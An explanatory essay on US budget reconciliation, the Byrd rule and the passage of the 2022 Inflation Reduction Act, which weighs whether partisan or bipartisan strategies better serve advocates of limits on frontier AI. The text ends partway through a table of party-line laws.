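# The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act as evidence that polarized issues can still win, and what it implies for limits on frontier AI

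## How one party can pass a law in Congress

The Inflation Reduction Act is a United States law of August 2022 that put hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy, mostly through tax credits, and let Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, negotiate some drug prices. No Republican in Congress voted for it. People who want limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training runs that produce them) disagree about what that vote means for them. Some fear that such limits will stall if they become one party's cause. Others answer that the 2022 law and the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, both passed with almost no votes from the other party. A third group accepts this history but thinks it shows only that spending can pass this way. The same may not be true of binding limits, meaning legal duties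 or prohibitions that a developer cannot escape by paying or by declining a subsidy.

An issue is polarized when the two main parties' politicians, and usually their voters, take opposite sides. A party-line law passes with the votes of one party and few or none from the other. Polarized issues sometimes lead to party-line laws, but Senate procedure makes some kinds of law much easier to pass this way than others. The argument about AI therefore depends partly on Senate rules that are unrelated to AI.

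### The ordinary route

A bill becomes law when both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. Both houses pass bills by simple majority, but the Senate must first vote to end debate, which for most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. So 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, a tactic called the filibuster. Senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but today, as the Newsweek reporter Jesus Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026), a senator can simply object. Opponents can usually filibuster both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster, which grew out of an 1806 change to the Senate's rules. A majority of senators could abolish it, but no majority has yet been willing to do so for ordinary bills.

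Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a party that wants to legislate alone needs unified control of the presidency, the House and the Senate. For an ordinary bill it also needs 60 senators, which is very rare. Democrats and allied independents had 60 for a few months in 2009 and early 2010, which is how the Affordable Care Act got through the Senate. Neither party has had 60 since. In 2022 the Democrats had 50 Senate votes and a vice president to break ties.

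The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. They will still be far from unified control, because they will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, as Mesa points out, and President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029.

### Reconciliation, step by step

The 2022 law avoided the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets a bill on spending, taxes or the debt limit pass the Senate by simple majority. Congress created the procedure in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 and first used it in 1980. The fullest plain account is *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

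The process starts with a budget resolution, a plan for spending and revenue that both houses must adopt in the same form. The resolution never goes to the president and does not become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2021). It also does not need 60 votes in the Senate. When Republicans brought up their 2025 resolution with 53 seats, Democrats could not stop it and instead filed hundreds of amendments to prolong the overnight session, according to Roll Call's *Senators get ready for overnight budget vote-a-rama* (2025).

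The important part of the resolution is its instructions to committees. Each one requires a named committee to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a set dollar amount over a set period, but cannot dictate which policies the committee chooses. A reconciliation bill may not include matters that belong to a committee without an instruction, so the instructions also determine which committees take part. Those committees write their portions, and each house's Budget Committee combines them without changing their substance.

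The bill's main advantage on the Senate floor is that it does not need 60 votes to end debate. Opponents cannot debate the motion to take it up, and the 1974 act limits debate on the bill itself to 20 hours, split equally between the two sides. The act does not limit the number of amendments, so after the 20 hours senators can keep offering them, usually with two minutes of explanation for each, until they have no more to offer or are too tired to continue. This process is called a "vote-a-rama". Amendments must be germane and must not add to the deficit beyond what the instructions allow. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass.

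The House has to pass the same text as the Senate, and in practice it accepts what the Senate can pass. According to the Congressional Research Service's list, the House ultimately accepted the Senate's version of every reconciliation bill that reached the president between 2010 and 2025. The Senate's rules on content therefore strongly shape the final law, even though they do not apply in the House.

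Last, the president signs or vetoes the bill, because reconciliation lets a party avoid the filibuster but not the veto. Congress considered 29 reconciliation bills between 1980 and February 2026. Of these, 24 became law, one failed in the Senate and four were vetoed. All four vetoes came from Democratic presidents facing a Republican Congress (Bill Clinton in 1995, 1999 and 2000, and Barack Obama in 2016).

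### How often a party can use it

One budget resolution can produce at most three reconciliation bills: one on spending, one on revenue and one on the debt limit. Congress has generally combined them in a single bill. But it can adopt more than one budget resolution in its two-year term, so a party with unified control can expect at least two attempts. Democrats passed two reconciliation laws this way in 2021 and 2022. The first, a pandemic relief law, took 34 days from budget resolution to signature, and the second, the Inflation Reduction Act, took 357. The average for the 24 reconciliation laws was 148 days.

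Republicans have used the procedure in the same way. They passed a large tax and spending law in 2025 and another reconciliation law, the twenty-fifth since 1980, in June 2026. The 2026 law gave nearly $70 billion to immigration enforcement and passed the House by 214 votes to 212 over Democratic objections (Superville and Binkley, *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda*, 2026).

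A third attempt went less smoothly. Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026) reports that in August the party put off even the budget resolution that would start the process. CBS News's *Thune says it's still an "open question" …* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, still didn't know whether he had the votes for a big defense package. A party can struggle to reach even a simple majority when its own members disagree.

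### What the Byrd rule keeps out

If reconciliation had no limits on content, a majority could put anything into a budget bill and the filibuster would mean very little. Senators saw this happening in the early 1980s. In 1985 Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, counted 122 items in that year's reconciliation bill that had no business there, and the Senate adopted Byrd's remedy by 96 votes to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) tells this history. The remedy, now section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, is the Byrd rule. It lets any senator object to a provision as "extraneous", which means that the provision does at least one of the following:

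1. It changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue.
2. It raises spending or cuts revenue although the committee responsible has missed its budget target.
3. It lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
4. It changes spending or revenue, but in a way that is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary part.
5. It would increase the deficit in years after the period that the bill covers, without savings in the same part of the bill to make up for it. (This is why the 2001 tax cuts had an expiry date.)
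6. It changes Social Security, the federal pension program.

The main obstacles to regulating through reconciliation are the rules that each provision must change federal spending or revenue and that this change can't be "merely incidental" to the provision's non-budgetary effects.

The need for a budgetary change has been the most common ground for objections, even though the rule sets no minimum amount. Of the 83 objections that the Senate disposed of between 1985 and August 2022, 40 rested on this ground alone. The text of the rule in the U.S. Code, *Extraneous matter in reconciliation legislation* (2020), counts changes in spending or revenue that come from altering the "terms and conditions" on which the government pays out or collects money, such as who qualifies for a benefit or who owes a tax. A reconciliation bill can therefore contain rules of conduct, provided that they are part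 of the terms on which the government pays or collects money.

How close that connection has to be is less clear. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the working rule that a provision with no adequate budgetary effect of its own can survive if it is a "necessary term or condition" of one that has such an effect. The word "necessary" is not in the statute, but it reflects the Senate's suspicion of big policies tied to small appropriations.

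"Merely incidental" is even vaguer, because the statute does not define it. The test compares a provision's effect on the budget with its other effects. A provision that involves a large sum of money can still fail, as a proposed minimum wage increase did in 2021. *Summary of the Byrd Rule*, a guide from the House Rules Committee, says the definition of extraneous matter is open to "considerable interpretation".

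The rule has one more exception, but a party acting alone can't count on it. A provision that originates in the Senate and has no budgetary effect can stay in the bill if, for example, it softens the direct effects of a provision that does have one and the two together reduce the deficit. The chairs and senior minority members of both the Budget Committee and the committee that wrote the exempted provision must certify this.

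### A worked example

Suppose that a party wants every sawmill to fit its saws with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. (The case is invented.)

The party could offer sawmills a tax credit worth 30% of the price of the brake. The credit works by reducing the money the Treasury collects from sawmills, so its budgetary effect is real and not incidental to something else. The drafters could limit the credit to brakes that stop the blade within five milliseconds. That is a technical safety standard in a tax law, but it decides who gets the credit, so it should pass as one of the terms on which the government collects revenue. The party would still need an instruction to the Senate Finance Committee with room for the lost revenue, and it would have to let the credit expire or pay for it in later years.

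Congress could instead require every sawmill to install the brake and fine those that don't. Fines are revenue, so the provision might well meet the demand for a budgetary change. But it would very probably still fail, because that revenue would be "merely incidental". Nobody wants the brake rule for the fines, and if every sawmill obeyed, there would be no revenue. Writing the requirement into the same section as the tax credit wouldn't help, because it isn't a term of the credit. The Treasury can subsidize brakes without forcing anyone to buy one.

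So with 51 votes, the party can probably get most sawmills to fit the brake by making it cheap. But an owner who dislikes brakes or the government can turn down the money and carry on without the brake.

### Who enforces the rule

The Byrd rule takes effect only when a senator raises a point of order, a formal objection that the text breaks the rules. The senator presiding over the chamber decides whether the objection succeeds. If it does, the offending words are removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Senators have objected to whole subtitles and to single words, and one objection removed the name "Inflation Reduction Act" from the 2022 law. A bill that arrives from the House with matter outside the jurisdiction of every instructed Senate committee can lose its protected status altogether and become an ordinary bill, open to a filibuster.

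It takes 60 votes to waive the rule or to overturn the presiding officer's decision on appeal. Up to August 2022, the Senate upheld 73 of the 83 objections at least in part and rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 23 of those 60 failed motions, at least 51 senators voted for the waiver, which was a majority but short of the 60 needed.

Most of the review happens in private, before any of this. The parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, goes through the draft with staff from both parties in a process known as the "Byrd bath", and the majority normally removes or rewrites whatever the parliamentarian advises against. As a result, there are few formal precedents, and outsiders often have to infer the rule's scope from reports of the parliamentarian's advice.

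The parliamentarian only gives advice, though. Elizabeth MacDonough, who has held the post since 2012, cannot remove anything from a bill, and majority leaders of both parties have replaced parliamentarians in the past. In June 2026 President Trump demanded that Thune fire her over advice against Republican provisions. Thune refused, saying that such advice goes against both parties at different times ("we lose a few, we win a few"), as Roll Call reported in *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026).

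The presiding officer could also ignore the parliamentarian's advice and rule that a provision complies. If the minority appealed, a simple majority could set the appeal aside. Weil considers this consistent with the Senate's rules but a major breach of its norms. Asked in 2025 about doing this for border security and taxes, Thune called it "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

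## The case that partisan causes can win

Some people who want limits on AI would not mind much if one party took up their cause. An early version of their argument appears in a 2019 online discussion about whether people worried about AI should donate to Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. One participant feared that AI safety would become another standard fight between Republicans and Democrats. Another replied that "plenty of major policy progress has come from partisan efforts". On this view, a party that adopts a cause brings it many new supporters and can pass major policy if it has a majority. Without a majority, those supporters can still win small changes inside government agencies or fund work outside government, as donors to environmental groups do. A proposal that both parties like is "more likely to be ignored". The same commenter would have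 preferred neutrality, all else equal, but didn't think this was a good enough reason to hold back.

Farm animal welfare is a popular idea that both parties ignore. Bollard (2024), in *How factory farmers block progress*, cites surveys in which 61% to 80% of Americans want better legal protection for farm animals, and notes that most voters across the political spectrum support such laws. But Congress last passed a law on the subject in 1978, and Bollard knew of no bill before Congress in 2024 that would regulate how farms treat animals.

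Bollard doesn't conclude that animal advocates should pick a party, because every farm animal welfare law Bollard knows of, in any country, passed with cross-party support. A reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that in US history, reformers have usually won major change faster when one side championed it, even if the result was less stable. The reader thought this may be the only way to beat very strong interests, as with slavery. Bollard answered that advocates had often tried to make animal welfare a left-wing cause and had never passed a law that way. The one-party route also needs Democrats to hold the House, the Senate and the presidency and to make the issue a priority. Bollard thought that women's suffrage, child labor laws and civil rights all had support in both parties, while in the United States, where it became more partisan than in Britain, abolition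 took a civil war.

A third commenter pointed out that this history conflates conflict between liberals and conservatives with conflict between the parties. In the 1950s to 1970s each party had a liberal and a conservative wing, so a reform could divide liberals from conservatives and still win votes from both parties, as civil rights and environmental laws did. Since then most liberals have ended up in one party and most conservatives in the other, so the same kind of disagreement now produces a party-line vote. The commenter was not an expert and had relied mostly on Wikipedia, but Bollard accepted the point, and had already allowed that the one-party path might be the only plausible one for climate change today. If this is right, old bipartisan votes, such as the Senate's 72 to 9 vote for a humane slaughter law in 1958, are a poor guide to what a reformer can get now.

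AI may be becoming a partisan issue too. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that nearly 70% of Republicans in Congress seem generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of Democrats seem generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party's members took the view more common in the other party. Some people on the left welcome a partisan fight over AI. In The New Republic in November 2025, Aaron Regunberg called opposition to AI "electorally compelling", according to The Nation (2025). Advocates of AI limits may therefore have less choice about whether the issue becomes polarized than participants in the 2019 discussion assumed.

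### What one success can prove

People who argue that partisan causes can win rely mainly on the Inflation Reduction Act. That one law is enough to refute the claim that polarization only stalls policy. But many people who worry about polarization make the weaker claim that it lowers a policy's odds of passing, and one success can't refute that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 causes come to be backed by only one party and 2 of them become law, while 20 others keep supporters in both parties and 6 of them become law. Partisan causes can win in this example, but only a third as often. Finding out whether the same is true of real causes would require counting failures as well as successes.

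Even a full count could mislead, because causes don't become partisan at random. A cause that threatens a powerful industry is more likely to face opposition from a party, and it would have been hard to win anyway. *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (Heninger 2024) attributes a decline in major US environmental laws to rising partisanship. Michael Goff, commenting on that essay in June 2026, doubted this explanation and suggested that critics of environmental laws had learned how to fight them by around the 1980s and would naturally gather in the more business-friendly party. If so, partisanship was largely a symptom of strong opposition, and avoiding it would not have saved many bills.

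The partisan camp can also accept that polarization makes a bill harder to pass and still favor it. Before a proposal can become law, politicians have to make a serious attempt at it, and then the attempt has to succeed:

P(law) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

When a party owns a cause, each attempt to pass a law could become less likely to succeed, but attempts could become common enough to raise the overall chance of a law. Suppose Congress seriously attempts an agreeable but obscure proposal 5% of the time, and 60% of those attempts succeed. The chance of a law is then 3%. If a party makes the proposal a priority, it might attempt it 40% of the time and succeed in only a quarter of those attempts, which gives 10%. These numbers are also invented, and it is easy to pick others that favor neutrality. The size of the law also matters, because a party's flagship bill may do more than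 a compromise would.

So we need to ask whether Democrats tried harder because climate was their party's issue, and whether their attempts were more or less likely to succeed.

### From the carbon cap to the Inflation Reduction Act

In 2009 Democrats tried to pass a binding limit. The American Clean Energy and Security Act would have capped greenhouse gas emissions from power plants, factories, refineries and other sources, and let companies buy and sell permits to emit under the cap. The targets were a 17% cut from 2005 levels by 2020 and an 83% cut by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. (The League is an environmental campaign group that scores members of Congress on their votes.)

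The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it. If those Republicans had voted no, the bill would have lost by 211 to 220. The cap was mostly a Democratic project, but Democrats could not pass it alone despite their large House majority.

The Senate did not bring a companion bill to the floor that year, and its Democratic leaders gave up on the cap in July 2010 without a vote. Democrats had held 60 seats for part of that time, but several of their senators from coal and manufacturing states were reluctant. Joe Manchin, then the Democratic governor of West Virginia, won a Senate seat that autumn after running a television advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the bill.

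Over the next decade climate change became, in Goff's words, "a central organizing principle for Democratic politics". Democrats did not get another chance to act on it alone until January 2021, when two runoff elections in Georgia gave them a 50–50 Senate to go with the House and the presidency. They used their first reconciliation bill for pandemic relief and included climate measures in their second.

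That second bill began as the Build Back Better Act. It was worth roughly $2 trillion and covered preschool, child care, paid family leave and an expanded child tax credit, as well as about $550 billion for climate and clean energy. Manchin, by then one of the 50 senators whose votes the party needed, had already forced out a program that would have paid utilities to add clean power and charged those that didn't. The House passed the rest on November 19, 2021. A month later Manchin said on Fox News that he could not support the bill, citing inflation and the national debt. No Republican was going to replace his vote, so the bill could not pass in that form.

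Talks restarted in 2022 and seemed to collapse again in mid-July. Then, on July 27, Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced an agreement on a much smaller bill. They still needed the support of Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat from Arizona. PwC's *US Senate begins budget reconciliation action on revised Inflation Reduction Act* describes the changes that secured it. The July bill had a 15% minimum tax on the profits that large corporations report to shareholders, and the revised version let companies leave certain investment costs out of the calculation.

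The Senate voted 51 to 50 to take up the bill on August 6, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and passed it by the same margin the next day. Fortune (2022) called the result a turnaround for what had seemed a "lost and doomed effort". In the House, Democrats won the procedural vote that set the terms of debate by 219 to 208 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Vote Series I*, 2022). The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on August 12, by 220 to 207, and President Biden signed it on August 16.

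| Bill | House Democrats (for–against) | House Republicans (for–against) | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon cap, June 2009 | 211–44 | 8–168 | No vote |
| Build Back Better, November 2021 | 220–1 | 0–212 | No vote |
| Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 | 220–0 | 0–207 | 51–50 |

A little over 13 years passed between the House's vote for a carbon cap and the signing of a major climate law. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency twice in that time, and succeeded in passing such a law only the second time.

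### What the law contained

News reports usually gave the law's size as about $740 billion, which was the new revenue and savings that Democrats expected over ten years. About $300 billion of that was meant to reduce the deficit, according to Ballotpedia's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*, which left about $440 billion to spend. The League of Conservation Voters' *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* (2022) puts the climate and energy share at $369 billion. Most of the rest extended subsidies for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

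The climate money went mainly into tax credits for clean electricity, clean vehicles, domestic manufacturing and energy efficiency. Projects could earn larger credits by meeting labor standards or by locating in low-income areas or areas that had depended on fossil fuels. The League counts $60 billion of the climate total as money for communities with heavy pollution. The act also imposed a fee on some methane emissions, which was closer to regulation than the other climate measures.

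The law paid for all this with the corporate minimum tax, a 1% tax on stock buybacks, stronger tax enforcement, and lower Medicare drug spending, partly through price negotiation.

The cost estimates for the climate part were always uncertain. Many of the tax credits had no cap, so the government would pay out more if more people and companies claimed them. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023), in *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition*, note that how quickly consumers adopted the new technologies would determine the law's eventual size.

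### What party ownership contributed

Democrats probably tried harder to pass climate legislation because the issue belonged to their party. Congress can pass few reconciliation bills, and every group in a party's coalition wants its priorities included. The climate provisions survived a year in which the bill shrank by more than half and lost preschool, child care, paid leave and the child tax credit. That would be hard to explain if climate had been only a mild concern of both parties. Still, Manchin's preferences decided much of what survived, and he was more willing to fund energy than new social programs.

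Party ownership also seems to have made Democrats more united. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against the carbon cap, but none voted against the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. In the Senate, Republicans repeatedly moved to send the bill back to a committee, which would have stalled it. The Senate Press Gallery's log of the session, *Saturday, August 6, 2022* (2022), lists one such motion after another failing on a 50–50 tie, so a single Democrat could have changed any of those results.

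But the comparison with 2009 is imperfect, because the cap would have raised energy costs for voters, while the 2022 law mostly handed out money. The Democratic membership in Congress had also changed. Many of the Democrats who opposed the cap came from conservative districts, and many of those districts elected Republicans in 2010. The remaining party was smaller and more united, which helps with a party-line vote but makes a majority less likely.

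Organized groups helped by accepting a compromise. To get Manchin's vote, Democrats wrote a bill that required the government to hold oil and gas lease sales and barred it from issuing new offshore wind leases unless it first offered large areas of seabed for drilling. In *Transformational Climate Investments (Inflation Reduction Act)*, the League of Conservation Voters calls the lease sales inconsistent with its goals and warns of further harm to people who live near drilling, but it still scored yes as the pro-environment vote. An environmental movement with no stake in the Democrats' success might have split over those leases, and a few senators on the left could have sunk the bill. The effect of donors is harder to judge. They gave Democratic politicians a reason to return to the subject after December 2021, but so did the approaching midterm elections and the wish to show results from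 two years in power.

None of this would have been enough without Manchin's vote. In a 50–50 Senate any Democrat could block the bill, and Manchin was the most willing to do so. His state mines coal and had voted for Donald Trump by almost 40 points in 2020. Manchin's terms included the lease sales and a promise from Democratic leaders to pursue faster permits for energy projects, including pipelines. They also included the law's name and its emphasis on cutting the deficit, since inflation was his stated reason for refusing the earlier bill.

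The health and tax provisions also mattered because they gave Democrats who cared less about climate something to vote for. The bill even helped coal miners, by making permanent a tax on coal that pays for the care of miners with black lung disease. In the Congressional Record's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* (2022), a senator from Virginia thanks the state's miners for never giving up and presents the bill as a promise kept to them.

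The Democrats would have passed nothing if they had had one senator fewer. With two or three more, they could have done without Manchin and might have passed something close to the Build Back Better Act. Party-line lawmaking is very sensitive to such small differences. Equally committed to the issue, the party could have ended up with $550 billion for climate or with none, depending on a few close Senate races.

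### Why Democrats chose subsidies over a carbon price

For about a decade before 2012, American climate policy centered on pricing carbon, through either a tax or tradable permits like those in the 2009 bill. Most economists like this approach because it lets each company find the cheapest way to cut emissions. Gazmararian and colleagues, three political scientists who study climate politics, argue that carbon pricing fails to win over voters because it visibly raises their costs. They think the 2022 law's focus on visible benefits probably contributed to its success.

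Their memo cites survey experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which Bechtel and Scheve told randomly chosen groups that a global climate agreement would raise their monthly household costs by different amounts. When the cost rose from 1% to 2% of national income, support fell by 20 percentage points. It also cites surveys finding that households would pay around $80 a year to reduce emissions. By one estimate, this would support a carbon price of as little as $2 to $8 per ton, compared with a recent estimate of $185 in damage per ton.

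The 2009 cap fits this pattern well. EESI (2009), a Washington policy institute, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency expected the cap to cost the average household between $80 and $111 a year, or only 22 to 30 cents a day. Even this government estimate, made before opponents had offered theirs, was as much as, or more than, the surveys suggest a typical household was willing to pay.

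Rebates make a carbon tax more popular in survey experiments, but Gazmararian and colleagues found little evidence that they changed political support in Canada and Switzerland, which have both adopted them, once organized opponents had mobilized. In another experiment, adding a partisan message eliminated the rebate's apparent benefit. According to the memo, a deeper problem is that the main benefit of a carbon price is preventing a future disaster, and a rebate doesn't make that benefit easier to see. Limits on frontier AI would have the same problem, and there is no obvious source of money for rebates.

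Subsidies make the benefit immediate. Americans want their energy cheap and clean, and Ansolabehere and Konisky found that price and environmental harm explain people's attitudes to energy sources better than party does. Stokes and Warshaw found that describing clean energy in terms of jobs could increase support, even among Republicans.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes studied bundling with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people packages of policies and vary each element independently to measure its effect on support. Adding social and economic programs such as affordable housing to a climate policy raised support among Democrats and people of color in particular, but not among Republicans. Bundling therefore helps hold one party's coalition together but is a poor way to win over the other party, which closely matches the 2022 vote. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley asked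 people to divide the revenue from an imagined carbon price among renewable energy, help for displaced workers, adaptation to climate change and payments to taxpayers. People divided the money among several uses, and their priorities varied with how climate change and the energy transition would affect the place where they lived.

These studies explain why voters would prefer a law like the Inflation Reduction Act to a carbon cap, but they don't establish why Congress chose subsidies. Senate rules also favored subsidies, since a tax credit fits easily into reconciliation, and so did Manchin, who objected to penalties on fossil fuels. Because all three factors favored the same design, this one case can't show how much public opinion mattered. The memo's hedge ("likely contributed") seems about right.

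### Popular provisions and no Republican votes

The public was less divided over the law's contents than Congress was in its vote. The Fulcrum's *Bipartisan majorities support most of the Inflation Reduction Act* reported surveys by the University of Maryland and Stanford University on 20 proposals that resembled parts of the law. Majorities supported 19 of them, and 13 had the support of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Those 13 included Medicare drug price negotiation and nine energy tax credits. Most Republicans did not support more money for tax enforcement, though 88% of Democrats and 68% of independents did.

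The surveys are limited because they tested the proposals separately, in wording that only approximated the final law. Erik Olsen of the Common Ground Committee, a group that promotes cooperation between the parties, doubted that the Republicans who liked the parts wanted the whole bill to pass. In another poll, which Gazmararian and colleagues cite, only 34% of the public thought the law would reduce global warming or the cost of electricity.

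Even so, the surveys support the case that partisan causes can win. Drug price negotiation and clean energy credits were popular with Republican voters, yet no Republican in either chamber voted for the bill. If Democrats had taken bipartisan support among the public as a reason to wait for it in Congress, they would probably have passed nothing.

They also make the Inflation Reduction Act an easier test than it first appears. Its supporters had to beat a united opposition party, but they did not have to impose something half the country hated. A cause that divided voters as sharply as politicians could do much worse. AI currently looks more like the 2022 law in this respect. NOTUS reports that voters in both parties mostly oppose data centers near their homes, even as their representatives increasingly disagree.

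Gazmararian and colleagues write that "a partisan climate law may be better than no law at all," but they see a drawback. Voters generally prefer bipartisan laws, partly because they expect such laws to last. In one national survey, 71% of people were unsure whether the government would keep its promises to invest in their communities. A month after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, about half the public expected Republicans to try to reverse it.

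## The case that partisan conflict usually stalls policy

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay for people who want governments to limit AI, argues that "a polarized issue is a stalled issue." Its main example is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners presented it as a threat to everyone's children. The essay gives two reasons. First, carbon taxes and drilling restrictions would have cost certain industries money, so those industries spent decades and billions of dollars persuading people that climate change was a left-wing pet cause. Second, the proposed solutions resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. According to the essay, climate activists then worsened the polarization by taking positions on many unrelated causes, which convinced persuadable Republicans that climate was part of a package they disliked.

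AI limits have both problems, since they threaten some of the world's richest companies and "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing. The essay proposes that AI safety organizations take no official position on other issues, that their public figures keep their views on other causes private, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties. It doesn't advise staying out of politics, which would be impossible for people who want licensing and treaties.

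Climate is an imperfect example of partisan conflict stalling policy, because Congress did eventually pass a large climate law on a party-line vote, 13 years after the House voted for a carbon cap. For someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, a delay that long is nearly as bad as failure.

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 post about the work of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, is more confident that advocates can avoid taking sides. It recommends that they require cosponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse, check open letters for insults to either party, and hire staff from both. It estimates that about four hours of training per person is enough to solve the problem.

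A commenter on the post replied that AI safety had already become somewhat partisan, even though advocates had not been careless. They had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power. The administration adopted some of them, and the commenter thought this alone had created lasting Republican opposition. The post's author thought the opposition was weaker, and had met Republican staffers in 2025 who were open to reducing catastrophic risks. But the author agreed that pushing for an executive order had been a mistake, because an order can't have cosponsors, and this one would have reduced the risk only slightly while making the necessary follow-up laws harder to pass.

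If the commenter is right, careful wording offers limited protection from partisan conflict. A policy matters only if someone in power adopts it, and when a president does, the other party has a new reason to object.

### The Secret Congress

Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon proposed a general theory of this problem in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, published in June 2021 in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring. They argue that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention.

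Yglesias and Bazelon's explanation starts from the fact that voters' opinion of the president strongly affects how they vote for Congress. A popular, well-known bill that passes with votes from both parties makes the president look successful, so members of the other party have a reason to block it even if they like what it does. Those who vote for it risk a primary challenge for helping the president. If few people have heard of the bill, it doesn't count as a win for the president, and members can support it safely. The two cite research by the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that the parties move further apart on an issue when the president champions it.

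One of their examples is a climate measure passed under President Trump, in which Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a potent group of greenhouse gases. Republicans could vote for it partly because nobody called it a climate bill.

But Yglesias and Bazelon advise reformers to avoid partisan labels only "if you don't have the votes to steamroll the opposition". They also accept that loud partisan campaigning can help pass bills if it wins elections by a landslide. Supporters of the partisan route could agree with all of this and aim for a landslide.

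The theory also had a mixed record over the following 18 months. Slow Boring listed gun control among the deadlocked issues, and The Week's *The Secret Congress paradox* described infrastructure as stalled. Congress passed laws on both within about a year. Both laws got Republican votes and heavy press coverage, so a bill doesn't have to be obscure to win support from both parties.

It is also hard to tell whether obscurity helps bills pass or whether uncontroversial bills get little attention because reporters cover conflict. A quiet campaign for AI limits would not make AI companies less opposed to them.

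Anton Leicht's *Seductive Salience* applies the theory to AI. Leicht expects that once AI becomes a major public concern, AI policy will depend more on the economy and the public mood than on the merits of any proposal. That might be acceptable for some questions, but Leicht thinks rules for frontier AI must be very precise and that most heavy-handed versions would do harm, for example by pushing the use of advanced models inside the companies that develop them. Leicht therefore wants experts on both sides to reach a compromise before the public takes sides, and writes that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail".

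Leicht concedes that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution in response to job losses, will never pass quietly, and that passing others quietly requires an industry willing to compromise. If companies oppose all regulation and spend heavily to prevent it, Leicht considers it rational for advocates to fight them publicly, although the resulting policy may be worse for everyone.

### Forty years of party priorities

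The best evidence on how often partisan bills succeed comes from *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026), which studies how majority parties get what they want. (Lee is the political scientist whose work Yglesias and Bazelon cite.) Curry and Lee identified 312 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2024. They drew these from the opening speeches of every House speaker and Senate majority leader, and from the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities, H.R. 1 to 10 in the House and S. 1 to 5 in the Senate.

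Congress passed a law on 152 of these, or 49%. Curry and Lee traced the history of each and sorted the successes by how the majority had managed it:

| Pathway | What the majority party did | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Back down | Began with a partisan proposal, then gave up contentious parts to win minority votes | 54% |
| Seek broad support | Worked with the minority from the start | 33% |
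| Steamroll | Passed a policy the minority strongly opposed, without significant concessions | 14% |
| Logroll | Combined its own priorities with some of the minority's | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 13% of the successes followed more than one pathway. In 78% of all successes, most of the minority party voted for the law in at least one chamber. In five of the 20 Congresses, the majority never steamrolled the minority.

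The chance that a majority party's priority became law without significant minority support was therefore about

0.14 × 152 ≈ 21 laws, and 21 ÷ 312 ≈ 7%.

By comparison, about 131 priorities, or 42%, became law with minority support.

Curry and Lee sorted the successes by pathway but not the 160 failures, so these figures don't show how often each strategy fails, or that a bipartisan strategy is six times as likely to work. If all 160 failures had been attempts to steamroll the minority, steamrolling would have succeeded 21 times out of 181, or 12% of the time. Some of the failures were surely something else, such as bipartisan talks that collapsed or bills that the majority itself couldn't agree on, so the true rate is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

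The list is also a sample of leaders' priorities, not of polarized issues. Some priorities had support in both parties from the beginning, and leaders may have left out some polarized issues because they saw no chance of winning. Those omissions would make partisan causes look more successful than they are. Including years of divided government, when a party can't pass anything alone, has the opposite effect.

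In more than half of the successes, the majority started with a strongly partisan bill and then compromised. A partisan start therefore doesn't rule out success, and advice to endorse only bills that already have cosponsors from both parties seems too strict. But Curry and Lee count any law that addresses the issue as a success, even if the majority gave up the parts it cared about most. In a frontier AI bill, the contentious part would probably be the binding limit, so a law could count as a success without it.

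Curry and Lee also found no trend over time. Steamrolling makes up no larger a share of recent successes than of successes in the 1980s, which suggests that the sorting of liberals and conservatives into separate parties has not closed the bipartisan route. Sorting could still have made success rarer on the most divisive issues, and Curry and Lee accept that "stalemate undoubtedly prevails on important issues".

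### The party-line laws since 2009

Curry and Lee list seven clear party-line victories between 2009 and 2025. The last falls outside the 312 priorities, which end in 2024.

| Law | Party | Year | How it got past the filibuster |
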